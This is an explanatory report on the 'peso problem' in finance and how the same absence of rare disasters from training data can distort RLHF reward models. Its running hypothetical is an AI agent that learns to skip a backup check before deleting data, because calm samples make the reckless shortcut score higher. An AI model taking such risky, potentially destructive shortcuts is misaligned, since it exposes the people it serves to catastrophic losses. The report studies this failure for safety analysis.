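# Reward models trained on data without catastrophes: the peso problem in learning from human feedback

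## What is a reward model, and what is the peso problem?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgements about examples of that behaviour, then use its scores to train the system. In finance, the peso problem arises when a rare disaster is possible but does not occur in the years an economist studies, so the average return from those years overstates what an investor should have expected. A reward model's scores also depend on a sample of the past, and they too can be distorted if that sample contains no disasters.

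Suppose a company uses an AI agent to free disk space on its servers. The agent can confirm that a backup exists before it deletes anything, or it can skip the check and save ten dollars' worth of time. Suppose also that skipping the check destroys the only copy of the customer database once in 2,000 runs, at a cost of a million dollars. Skipping the check then loses an average of 490 dollars per run. But someone who reviews 500 such runs has a 78% chance of seeing no loss at all, in which case each one looks ten dollars better than a run with the check. Unless the reviewers mark down the missing check itself, a reward model fitted to their judgements will score skipping the check above doing it. An investor can overvalue a bond in the same way by studying its returns over years without a default.

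### Learning from human comparisons

Developers rely on human judgement because nobody can write a formula that measures how helpful an answer is or how well an errand was done. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

First, people compare trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a system, which for a chat model is a prompt and its response. A labeller typically reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes forms that also ask how much better it is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which response won. Both responses can be wrong, so the winner isn't necessarily good. Lambert also explains that developers prefer to collect responses from the model in training or a closely related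 one, because data from unrelated models works less well. The comparisons therefore cover what recent models happen to do in the responses labellers see. A serious collection effort costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, which limits how many rare events the data can include.

Second, developers fit the reward model to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two trajectories, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

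P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes it towards 0 or 1. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimises a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln P(chosen trajectory preferred to rejected trajectory)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula then puts the chance that a labeller prefers A at 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, in which case the next adjustment pulls the two scores together. If 70% of labellers choose A over many comparisons of the same pair, the best fit is a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because a score has meaning only in relation to other scores. Suppose A is the quick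 disk clean-up without a backup check and B is the slow one with it. If 70% of labellers prefer the quick run, the best fit scores it about 0.85 higher, even though it is reckless.

In the third step, developers train the policy, the rule (here usually a neural network) by which the system chooses its actions. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty for straying from the policy's starting point, so that training maximises the average of

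r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π(y|x) the probability that the current policy gives that response, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the starting policy. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the current policy's probability distribution has moved from the starting policy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. With β at 0.1, a response that has become eight times as likely carries a penalty of about 0.21, which its score must offset. The penalty exists because the reward model's scores are most trustworthy for behaviour like that in the comparisons.

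The second and third steps do not use the true reward, which is how good the behaviour really is by the designers' standards. Those standards affect the policy only through the scores, which depend on what labellers saw.

### The peso before and after 1976

Mexico fixed its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar in 1954 and kept it there for 22 years. In the 1970s, Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than comparable deposits in the United States. Judging by the exchange rate's record alone, investors seemed able to earn the extra interest without risk by changing dollars into pesos, depositing them, and later changing them back at the same rate.

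Then, at the start of September 1976, the Mexican government let the peso float. Time's *MEXICO*, a news report published shortly afterward, gives the example of an American saver. Before the float, 2,000 dollars bought a 25,000-peso bond that paid 240 dollars a year at 12% interest. At 20 pesos to the dollar, the same bond was worth 1,250 dollars and paid 150 a year. If a dollar deposit had paid 6% (an assumed rate, for illustration), the saver would have earned an extra 120 dollars a year by holding pesos, and the loss from the float equaled more than six years of those extra earnings. A yearly devaluation risk of about one in seven would have made the two investments equally good on average. Until the float, though, the saver's records would have shown the extra 120 dollars every year and no loss.

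Accounts differ on the size of the fall, partly because they measure different things. Two Federal Reserve economists, Maroni and Truman (1976), in *Analytical Aspects of the Mexican Economic Situation*, put the fall in the peso's dollar value at 37% in mid-September. Meza, in *The History of Mexico*, measures the rise in the price of a dollar, from 12.5 to 19.4 pesos, and gets 55.2% for nearly the same move. Discussions of the peso problem usually give 46%, which implies a rate of about 23 pesos to the dollar and so presumably includes a further fall later in the year.

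Many people expected the peso to fall. Time reported months of devaluation rumours, inflation of 15% a year and bankers who were "not overly surprised". The underlying problem was the budget deficit, which, by Meza's figures, reached 6% of GDP before interest payments in 1975. The government covered it partly by borrowing abroad and partly by creating money too quickly for the fixed exchange rate to last.

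The interest gap is cruder evidence than the standard story implies. Maroni and Truman note that the Bank of Mexico set deposit rates itself, and that in 1973 and 1974 it did not let them keep up with rising dollar rates. Savers who feared a devaluation could still move their money into dollars, so the bank had a reason to keep paying a premium. But because officials chose the rate, the gap is not a direct measure of how likely the market thought a devaluation was.

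Economists encountered the peso problem when testing whether markets work. A forward contract sets an exchange rate today for a trade at a later date. If traders use their information well, the forward rate should be right on average, with errors in both directions canceling out. If traders see a small chance of a large devaluation, they will set the forward price of the peso below the official rate. Every month the peg holds, the peso will turn out to be worth more than that forward price, so the traders' errors will all be in the same direction until the devaluation happens. An economist whose data end before then will conclude that the traders were irrational, although they may have judged the odds correctly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) defines the peso problem in this sense, saying that prices that allow for an extreme possibility can make a sound market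 look flawed. The traders' prices reflect what could happen (the view ex ante), while the economist's sample contains only what did happen (the view ex post). How large the resulting error can be depends on the odds and size of the disaster.

Economists generally credit the idea to Milton Friedman, who noticed the gap in interest rates and took it as a sign that investors feared a devaluation. It is not known where the term began. The first empirical work appears to be an unpublished manuscript that Kenneth Rogoff wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. The idea reached the journals with Krasker (1980), *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, and the quotation marks in the title suggest that the phrase was already in use. Krasker studied the forward market between the German mark and the pound during Germany's hyperinflation, rather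 than the Mexican peso. Earlier researchers had judged that market inefficient. Krasker argued that a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate can invalidate the standard tests, applied an alternative one, and reversed their conclusion.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the theory on misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what its designers want) measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. This measure cannot distinguish an assistant that does a mediocre job from one that ruins its owner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points.

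Baseline value is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that performs below it does harm, but harm comes in degrees. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner worse off than no robot would have, yet hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Orthogonal value marks the catastrophic end of the scale. It is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, it is the value of a random trajectory that is independent of the designer's preferences and follows the simplest possible distribution, the one with the shortest computer program.

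Marklund and colleagues illustrate the drop from baseline value to orthogonal value with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A human player spends a long time building a city and then can bring in an AI helper. Baseline value is the worth of that city and of its continued growth as humans keep building it. Orthogonal value can be pictured as the worth of a world made by filling a billion cells at random with 440 kinds of block. That world would almost certainly contain no houses or parks, and the player's work would be gone. It would still be much better than the worst case, which in their example is a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia of them. They avoid worst-case value as a reference point because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do, whereas they are concerned with agents that cause ruin as a by-product of some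 other goal, much as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

Writing V∅ for baseline value and V⊥ for orthogonal value, they call performance V "η-catastrophic", for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

When η is 0, the threshold is the baseline value, and when η is 1, an agent at the threshold has undone everything that separated the baseline from a world indifferent to human wishes. In a toy example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state that people have already brought about, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. Performance of 3.9 or less would be half-catastrophic. A policy worth 8 is suboptimal if a better one would be worth 9, but it is still beneficial because it exceeds the baseline.

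V in this definition is an expectation formed before the agent runs. It averages over chance and over the designer's uncertainty, including uncertainty about how to specify their own preferences. One terrible run therefore does not settle whether performance was catastrophic, and a policy with a small risk of ruin may not count as catastrophic. For example, a policy that earns 9 in an ordinary run and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 0 has an expected performance of 8.99, well above the toy example's baseline. The conclusion changes if ruin is far worse than orthogonal value, or if the risk recurs. A daily risk of one in a thousand adds up to more than 60% over a thousand days.

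A catastrophe, as a single event, is a rare outcome so bad that it can outweigh the gains of many ordinary trajectories. Losing the database is one, because the harm equals the combined benefit of 100,000 quick clean-ups. Marklund and colleagues use their scale to grade the policies that risk such events.

### How the two fields line up

No publication appears to apply the peso problem to reward modelling by name. This report connects the two by analogy, and no experiment has measured the connection.

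| Finance | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| A sample of past returns | A set of trajectories that labellers have compared |
| A disaster absent from the sample | A catastrophe absent from the trajectories |
| The econometrician, who estimates from the sample what an asset pays | The reward model, which scores behaviour |
| An investor who acts on the estimate | The policy, which training adjusts to raise its score |
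| The market that foresees the disaster | Unsettled |

The analogy between the peso problem and reward modeling is imperfect. An econometrician averages returns in dollars or pesos, while a reward model is fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, so the error from missing rare disasters may differ in form or size. An investor can also read the news before trusting an average, whereas during training the policy is guided only by the reward model's score and a penalty for moving away from its starting model.

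The empty cell in the table matters more. Investors in Mexico knew the peso might be devalued, a risk that did not show in the record of returns, and the economist's mistake was to overlook what they knew. In RLHF, labellers might supply this kind of knowledge if they mark down a run for a danger that did not materialise. Designers might also supply it if they know the system well enough to worry about what it has not yet done. It is also possible that nobody will, and then the training data would contain nothing equivalent to the gap in interest rates that caught Friedman's attention.

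## How do missing disasters distort estimates of investment returns?

When a possible disaster is missing from the records, the average recorded return is higher than the true expected return by the probability of the disaster times the loss it would bring. The simplest case is a currency that can take only two values.

### A peg that might break

Let S₀ be the dollar value of a currency while its peg holds, and S₁ its value after a devaluation. Traders believe, correctly, that the peg will break within a year with probability p. Their best forecast of the currency's value a year from now is

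F = (1 − p)S₀ + pS₁ = S₀ − p(S₀ − S₁)

The currency is worth p(S₀ − S₁) more than the forecast if the peg holds and (1 − p)(S₀ − S₁) less if it breaks. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors cancel, so the traders are right on average.

If traders see a 5% chance each year that the peso will fall 46%, the usual figure for Mexico's devaluation, their average forecast is 2.3% below the peg. That forecast is 2.3% of the peg's value too low in a calm year and 43.7% too high in the year of the devaluation. At these odds there are 19 calm years for each devaluation, so the errors cancel over time (19 × 2.3 = 43.7). An economist whose data end before the devaluation sees only the forecasts that were too low. Such data are not very unlikely, because a peg with a steady 5% yearly risk of devaluation has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 22 years, as Mexico's did.

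The standard test of whether traders are rational is whether their average error differs from zero by more than chance would allow. Suppose everyday market noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 3% a year. Over 22 calm years, the average error of 2.3% is then about 3.6 standard errors from zero, and economists usually reject a hypothesis at two. More calm years strengthen the false conclusion that traders are irrational, because the standard error shrinks while the average error stays at 2.3%.

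The traders' mistakes can also look predictable. If rumours raise the chance of devaluation from 5% to 10%, the forecast drops to 4.6% below the peg, and if the peg holds, the error doubles. In a calm sample, the gap between the forward price and the peg therefore predicts each year's error, and the traders seem to have ignored information in their own prices. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (1989) presents a model in which fully rational traders make seemingly predictable errors like these, and forward prices can even point in the wrong direction.

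A missing disaster reverses the ranking of two options only when its probability times its cost exceeds the visible advantage of the risky one. In the disk clean-up, that product is 500 dollars a run, enough to make a losing shortcut look profitable. The peso error is milder, because a saver who earned six percentage points of extra interest on pesos would still have come out ahead, on average, after subtracting the error of 2.3 points.

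### Disasters that come too seldom

The estimate can be wrong even if the sample includes some disasters. If the disaster struck in a fraction f of the years in the sample, the average error is (p − f)(S₀ − S₁). One devaluation in 40 years, when the true rate is one in 20, leaves half the error from a sample with no devaluations. If disasters happened more often than p, the error changes sign and the sample makes the currency look worse than it is.

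The event does not have to be a crash. *Peso Problems* (Evans, 1995) defines the problem as arising when investors, in forming their expectations, take into account a possible sudden shift in the distribution of future shocks to the economy. A change of government policy can be such a shift.

Between 1979 and 1982, investors were considering the possibility of one such change. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve stopped holding interest rates near a target and let them swing widely. The average rate on one-month Eurodollar deposits (dollar deposits held outside the United States) rose from 7.6% in the mid-1970s to 15.3%. Newspapers speculated that political pressure would force the Fed to return to its old policy, which it did in late 1982. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, asked whether that expectation explains why three-month deposits earned less,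 relative to a series of one-month deposits, during those years than before.

Lewis writes the three-month rate as the average of the one-month rates investors expect, plus a premium for risk. Each expected rate is an average of the forecasts under the two policies, weighted by the odds of a switch. Suppose investors expect one-month rates of 15% if the policy continues and 8% if the Fed reverses it, and put the chance of a reversal at 10% by next month and 20% by the month after. The possibility of a reversal then lowers the three-month rate by a third of (0.10 × 7 + 0.20 × 7), or 0.7 percentage points. While the Fed stays its course, anyone who locks in money for three months earns 0.7 points less than someone who renews a one-month deposit. A reversal would have rewarded those who locked in their money, so its absence makes their returns look too low. The forecasts are rational, and the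 shortfall would disappear in a sample long enough to include both policies in their proper proportions. Lewis's model passed its statistical tests and gave plausible odds of a policy change.

Economists have also applied the idea to cases where the unusual regime appeared in the data, but less often than investors had reason to expect. Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (1997), in *Peso Problem*, call this a "generalized peso problem". They used it to defend the expectations hypothesis, the theory that long-term interest rates reflect the short-term rates investors expect, which American data seemed to contradict. They argued that periods of high interest rates may have been too scarce in the American sample, and they estimated how rates switch between regimes using data from seven countries. Allowing for this considerably weakened the evidence against the theory, but it remained somewhat implausible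 that their model had produced the American data. The model fit well only when they also let the premium on long-term bonds vary over time.

### Why stocks pay more than bills

Economists' longest argument about missing disasters concerns the stock market. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared American stocks with short-term government debt from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, stocks had returned about 7% a year and the debt 0.8%, a gap of 6.2 points called the equity premium. Investors should want some extra return for holding stocks, which tend to do badly when times are hard. But with reasonable settings, Mehra and Prescott's model produced a premium of at most 0.35 points, because consumption in the United States had been too steady to justify more. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle.

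Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, proposed that the records understate the risk. The original model allowed for good and poor years, with consumption growth a little above or below average. Rietz added a rare crash and changed nothing else. With a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a crash that halves output, the model could produce a premium of 6.3 points and a risk-free return of 0.9%, close to the actual figures. A crash that cuts output by a quarter could produce similar figures only if it was about eight times as likely and investors were much more averse to risk. On this account, Rietz wrote, stockholders "have been compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur".

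In these models, an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With γ = 4, a person whose consumption has fallen by half values an extra dollar 2⁴ = 16 times as much as before. Economists commonly put γ between 2 and 5, though some accept values up to 10.

Rietz's solution attracted little support at first. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, attributed this to a belief that the required disasters were too frequent and too large to be realistic. To check, Barro counted falls of 15% or more in output per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century. Barro excluded five post-war demobilisations, in which consumers had mostly not cut their spending, which left 60 contractions in 3,500 country-years, a rate of 1.7% a year. The contractions averaged 29%, but 24 were at least 30% and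 ten were at least 45%. The American Depression of 1929–1933, at 31%, was close to the average. Germany and Greece each lost 64% of output per person around the Second World War.

Two steps lead from these figures to a premium. Suppose stocks lose a fraction b of their value in a disaster, in line with the fall in consumption, while bills keep theirs. A dollar lost at such a time hurts (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as a dollar lost in an ordinary year. To make up for this, stocks must beat bills in calm years by p·E[b(1 − b)^(−γ)], where E denotes an average over possible disaster sizes. Over the long run disasters take back p·E[b] of that. What remains is the true premium:

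p·E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)]

Barro's full equation reduces to this once one leaves out the contribution of ordinary fluctuations, which is only 0.16 points in Barro's main calibration, and the chance that governments default on their bills. With p at 1.7% and γ at 4, the formula gives these amounts in percentage points a year:

| Size of every disaster | True premium | Extra in a sample without disasters |
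|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 29% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 12.8 | 0.9 |

The size of disasters matters at least as much as their frequency. Doubling the probability of a disaster doubles the premium, but raising the loss from 29% to 40% more than triples it. The average size of past disasters is therefore a poor guide to the premium, because in the formula a single contraction of 64% adds as much as 44 contractions of 29%. When Barro used the whole range of historical sizes, he got a premium of 3.6 percentage points, even though the average contraction was only 29%.

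That calculation also allowed for disasters in which bondholders lose money. In the Great Depression, stocks lost an average of 15% a year after inflation while bills gained 7.5%. During the Second World War, bills lost about 18% a year to inflation, slightly more than stocks lost. Barro therefore assumed that bills partly default in 40% of disasters, which makes them less attractive and shrinks the premium. Company debt raises the premium, because lenders have first claim on what is left and shareholders absorb more of the loss. With typical borrowing the premium rises to 5.4 points, compared with about 7 in the records of the big industrial economies. This result is sensitive to γ, and falls to 2.4 points if γ is 3 instead of 4.

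### The premium is not the error

The table's two columns of results are easy to confuse because the true premium and the extra amount both concern disasters and both raise the return on stocks in a calm sample. The true premium compensates investors for bearing risk, and they would still earn it, on average, over a long sample that contained disasters in their true proportion. The extra amount, p·E[b], is a measurement error that would disappear in such a sample. It equals the p(S₀ − S₁) of the currency example, expressed as a share of the stock's value.

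In Barro's calibration, a sample without disasters raises the measured average stock return by about half a percentage point a year, and the equity premium by 0.4 points after allowing for company debt. Barro called these effects "only moderate" and concluded that the possibility of disaster affects prices far more than the absence of disasters from the sample affects average returns. On this theory, most of the equity premium is therefore not a peso problem in the narrow sense.

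A reward model's error is analogous to the small column. An investor with γ = 0, who cares only about averages, demands no premium but still overestimates the average return by p·E[b]. A designer who wants only the best average outcome from an AI system is in the same position. The investor's error is a modest half a point because the disasters in Barro's count, though terrible, destroyed about a third of one year's output, whereas the clean-up agent stands to lose 100,000 times what it gains on a good run.

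A country can easily go decades without a disaster. At Barro's rate of 1.7% a year, the chance of 50 years without one is 42%. *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing* (Tsai and Wachter, 2015) uses the usual example, the United States after 1945, to show what a quiet record can and cannot establish. If disasters had a 10% yearly chance, the probability of 65 quiet years would be about one in a thousand, so disasters are almost certainly less frequent than that. At 1.7%, the probability is about one in three, so 65 quiet years can't rule out Barro's rate.

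Tsai and Wachter also explain why economists so often treated those decades as sufficient. Under a normal distribution, small, frequent movements reveal how likely large ones are, so 65 years of data are more than enough to measure the risk. If disasters have a separate cause, small movements don't reveal how likely they are, and investors can rationally fear a disaster even after decades of evidence that seems to count against it. In *Non-Falsified Expectations and General Equilibrium Asset Pricing*, Danthine and Donaldson (1998) added a very small chance of depression to a standard business cycle model, then compared the economy's full range of outcomes with what an observer would record if the depression never came. Their model produced a premium of 6.2% with only moderately risk-averse people.

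### Mistaken conclusions about investors

An economist who overlooks disasters has to explain the high return on stocks some other way, most obviously by assuming that investors are extremely risk-averse. Without disasters, the premium in Barro's model is γσ², where γ is investors' risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth, about 2% in calm decades. With disasters included and γ set at 4, stocks in a calm sample beat bills by 3.9 percentage points before any allowance for company debt. Someone who attributed all of this premium to ordinary fluctuations would calculate γ as 0.039 / 0.02², or about 98, instead of the model's 4. Investors with a γ of 98 would value an extra dollar about 30,000 times as highly after a 10% fall in consumption.

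Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf (2022), in *Peso problems in the estimation of the C-CAPM*, analyse this mistake in the consumption-based capital asset pricing model, the standard theory linking asset returns to people's spending. They find that implausible estimates of risk aversion, and of how much people discount the future, can be explained if investors expected a catastrophe that happened not to occur. When the risk-free interest rate is constant, the distorted estimates make the theory fit the calm data almost perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the estimates are right. When the rate varies, large and persistent errors can remain. They also describe how to avoid the bias by correcting the equations that calm-sample averages are supposed to satisfy, though this requires the economist to consider the disaster in the first place.

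### Does a slow disaster count?

Mehra and Prescott (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, replied to Rietz in the same issue of the journal and did not accept his solution. One of their objections, which others later developed, concerns the speed of the crash. American consumption took four years to fall by about 25% in the Great Depression, but Rietz's crash happens all at once. Barro likewise added up each country's losses from the start of a contraction to its end and treated the total as a single drop.

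Tsai and Wachter show that if γ is 10.5, a 1% yearly chance of a sudden 25% fall gives a premium of 4.8 points. A 4% chance of a 7% fall has about the same expected loss, but the premium is only 0.31 points. The difference comes from the curvature visible in the table, which means that investors fear one large loss much more than four small losses that add up to the same amount.

In *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, Ghosh and Julliard (2012) conclude from several tests that rare events probably do not explain the puzzle. Instead of giving each year in the sample equal weight, as ordinary methods do, they let the weights vary so that bad years could count for more if they had been unusually scarce. The estimate of γ for the United States was still 28.5. Because reweighting cannot account for disasters missing from the data, they also replaced the Great Depression in the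 American record with each of 58 disasters from other countries in turn, keeping each one's actual length. The estimate of γ never fell below 10, and its median was about 41.

They then varied how often disasters occur. When losses were spread over several years, as they actually were, a γ of 10 required a new disaster about every 10 years, and a γ of 4 required one every 6.6 years. When all of a disaster's losses fell in a single year, a γ of about 4 was enough at the familiar rate of 1.7%. Barro's result and theirs come from much the same history, and they differ almost entirely because of how the losses are timed.

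Barro had anticipated the problem and tried periods of three and five years instead of an instant. After he adjusted for the growth each country missed during its contraction, the premium was still 4.6 and 3.8 points. But each disaster in that version still falls within one period, so it does not fully answer the objection. Tsai and Wachter offer a better reply. In the simplest models, investors fear only immediate changes in consumption. Real disasters come in clusters, so the first bad year is a warning of more to come. If investors also dislike unresolved uncertainty, the warning itself makes them worse off, and the premium returns to roughly the size it would have if the whole loss came at once. This reply is plausible, but it gives up part of the theory's appeal, which was that rare disasters explained the premium with ordinary preferences.

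Ghosh and Julliard worked out how likely each past year would have to be for the theory to succeed with a γ of 10, then used those probabilities to generate thousands of artificial histories. Only about 2% contained a puzzle as large as the one in the American data since 1929. They argue that if rare disasters explain the puzzle, then the puzzle is itself a rare event. But the artificial histories consist only of years that really happened, so they could not include a disaster worse than any in the American record. Such a disaster is the case that matters most for a peso problem, so the result is less damaging to the disaster explanation than it sounds.

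The other difficulty is that disasters may explain the high return on stocks in general while making it harder to explain why some stocks return more than others. Nearly all stocks fall together in a crash, so giving crashes more weight makes stocks look more equally risky. With this extra weight, the share of the differences in return that the standard theory could explain fell from 79% to 0.1% for ten portfolios grouped by recent performance.

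### The charge that unseen disasters can explain anything

A critic can accept the arithmetic and still object that nobody can test the rare-disaster explanation. In a 2008 lecture, the economist John Campbell called rare disasters "dark matter for economists", after the invisible substance that cosmologists infer from the motions of galaxies. If the yearly probability of a disaster is 0.5%, the chance of 65 years without one is 72%. If the probability is 2%, the chance is 27%. Such a record is weak evidence for either probability over the other, yet if disasters destroy 40% of output, the premium is 1.3 percentage points in the first case and 5.4 in the second. An economist can therefore choose whichever probability fits the stock market, and a calm sample won't rule it out.

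Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019), in *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, quantify this complaint by comparing how precisely a model's parameters can be estimated from economic data alone and with the model's own predictions about asset prices added. A large gap means that nearly all the information about disasters comes from the prices the disasters are supposed to explain. They prove that as the gap grows without limit, even the best statistical test loses its power to detect a false model. Models with a large gap also tend to fit past data well and new data badly. More data of the same kind doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it makes both estimates more precise and can leave the gap just as wide.

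According to Chen and colleagues, researchers usually defend assumed values by arguing that the values are acceptable unless the data reject them, and that their success in explaining prices is evidence for them. If the data could not have rejected the values, the first argument does not test them and the second is circular.

A designer who worries about a catastrophe missing from a reward model's data would face the same objection, because someone who can pick the catastrophe's probability freely can justify either requiring a safety check or skipping it. Suppose that 500 runs without a backup check have all gone well. That record is likely whether skipping the check destroys the database once in 2,000 runs or once in 200,000. The check is well worth its ten dollars at the first rate but wasteful at the second, where the expected loss from skipping it is five dollars per run.

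This criticism does not apply to every model that includes disasters. Chen and colleagues find that versions of the same model can fit past data about equally well but differ greatly in how easily they can be refuted. In models where the risk of disaster changes over time, the weakest point is the assumption about how long a period of heightened risk lasts, more than the average frequency or size of disasters. They also recommend estimating the disasters from economic records first, then holding those values fixed while using asset prices to estimate the rest. A model estimated this way will fit the past less closely, but it can do better on new data when there is a lot of dark matter.

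Barro largely estimated the frequency and size of disasters from output records before calculating what stocks should earn. Ghosh and Julliard therefore had specific estimates to challenge. Using the same list of contractions, they spread each one over the years it actually lasted and showed that the required disaster frequency rose from 1.7% to 15%. The evidence for this came from other countries, since the calm American decades could not have provided it.

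## What does a reward model learn about a catastrophe it has never seen?

A reward model learns about an unseen catastrophe only through what it learns about other things. A trajectory that labellers never compared with another adds no term to the training loss, so no comparison directly corrects its score, even if that score is very wrong.

If a reward model were a table with a separate entry for every trajectory, the entry for a catastrophe nobody had compared would keep its starting value forever. But real reward models use the same parameters for all trajectories. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe the usual design. Developers start from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and they replace its last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a single number:

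r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt x and the response y, and w is a list of weights. Training adjusts both w and the network that produces h, so each comparison also shifts the scores of trajectories that nobody compared. The size and direction of the shift depend on which trajectories the network represents as similar. An unseen catastrophe gets its score through this generalisation.

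Many rules can fit the same comparisons. One rule might give points for speed, while another gives the same points for speed and subtracts a large number for destroyed data. If no run in the comparisons destroyed data, the two rules have the same loss. Statisticians would say the penalty is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces a known fault, reward confusion, to the same cause: limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

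### How likely and how bad

Suppose a maintenance agent can take a shortcut that earns a true reward of +1 when it goes well. With probability 1 in 10,000 the shortcut destroys customer data, for a reward of −50,000. The careful procedure always earns 0. The shortcut's true mean is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−50,000) ≈ −4

so the agent should never take it. To get this right, a reward model has to reflect two facts that the comparisons may lack: how likely the shortcut is to destroy data, and how bad destroyed data would be. An error of a factor of ten in either one is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 50,000, or the probability 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the shortcut's mean would be +0.5.

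The severity of the data loss determines the score of a run in which it happens. Its probability should lower the score of every run that uses the shortcut, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. Someone judging without knowing the outcome would value each of those runs at −4, because the agent took the same gamble every time.

A reward model can therefore score destroyed data at −50,000 and still score a lucky shortcut at +1. The low score would influence the policy only if the policy destroyed data during training, which happens about once in 10,000 attempts. A reward model might also make the opposite mistake and mark down every run that skips a backup check, but by only half a point, as if the worst outcome were a minor nuisance. That penalty would be too small to make the shortcut the worse option.

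### How many clean runs are enough?

Assume for now that labellers judge each trajectory by its outcome. In 2,000 trajectories that use the shortcut, the chance that the disaster never appears is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 82%, and the measured mean is then exactly +1. In the remaining 18% of cases the measured mean is too low, because a single disaster lowers it to −24. No sample of this size has a mean anywhere near −4, even though −4 is the expected mean.

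If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not occurring in n trials, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

For 2,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 667. At that rate the shortcut's mean would be about −74, far worse than the real one.

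The shortcut breaks even when the probability of disaster is about 1 in 50,000. Showing that it is worthwhile would take about 150,000 runs without a disaster, enough to bring the upper bound of 3/n down to 1/50,000. Detecting the danger takes fewer runs, because 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster at the true rate. But if another shortcut had the same gains and losses, 30,000 runs without a disaster would not show that it was safe enough to use.

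These are large numbers for a single habit of a single agent. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of preference judgements. The reward models that Puri and Prakash studied had learned from many more, 26 million curated pairs. But such a dataset covers a vast range of requests, so few of its pairs are likely to be trials of any one shortcut.

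The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the shortcut is dangerous only on servers with a broken backup system, and one server in 10,000 has a broken one. A company that runs the shortcut 150,000 times on the same 100 servers has tested only 100 servers. There is a 99% chance that all of their backups work, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the shortcut is safe on the next server the agent visits.

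### Missing by chance and missing by design

The calculation so far assumes that the disaster is missing from the data by chance and would almost certainly appear with enough trials. But the way developers gather data can also rule out a catastrophe at any sample size. For example, a sandbox (an isolated test environment) may contain no customer data to destroy. A million clean runs there would put the upper bound on the risk at 3 in a million, but that bound would apply only to the sandbox, where the risk was already zero.

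Selection can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A run that takes down the server may leave no complete log, so labellers never compare it with other runs. Economists call the equivalent problem in finance survivorship bias. Suppose every fund has a true average return of zero. Steady funds gain or lose 5% in a year with equal probability, and volatile funds gain or lose 30%. Any fund that loses more than 20% closes and drops out of the database. The steady funds all survive and still average zero, but the surviving volatile funds average a gain of 30%, so an investor who studies the database will conclude that riskier funds earn much higher returns.

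In *Survival*, a general analysis of this effect, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) found that studying only the securities that survived creates a spurious relationship between return and risk. They noted that this bears on the equity premium puzzle. Survivorship can also make luck look like skill. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown and co-authors (1992) gave numerical examples in which it made performance look predictable enough to explain the evidence that mutual funds that did well in the past tend to do well later.

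More data may make the problem worse, although it would shrink an error caused by a small sample. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* shows that when funds close after several years of poor results, the bias in average performance typically grows with the length of the sample. In its data, the bias rose from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years, because a longer period gives more weak funds time to close.

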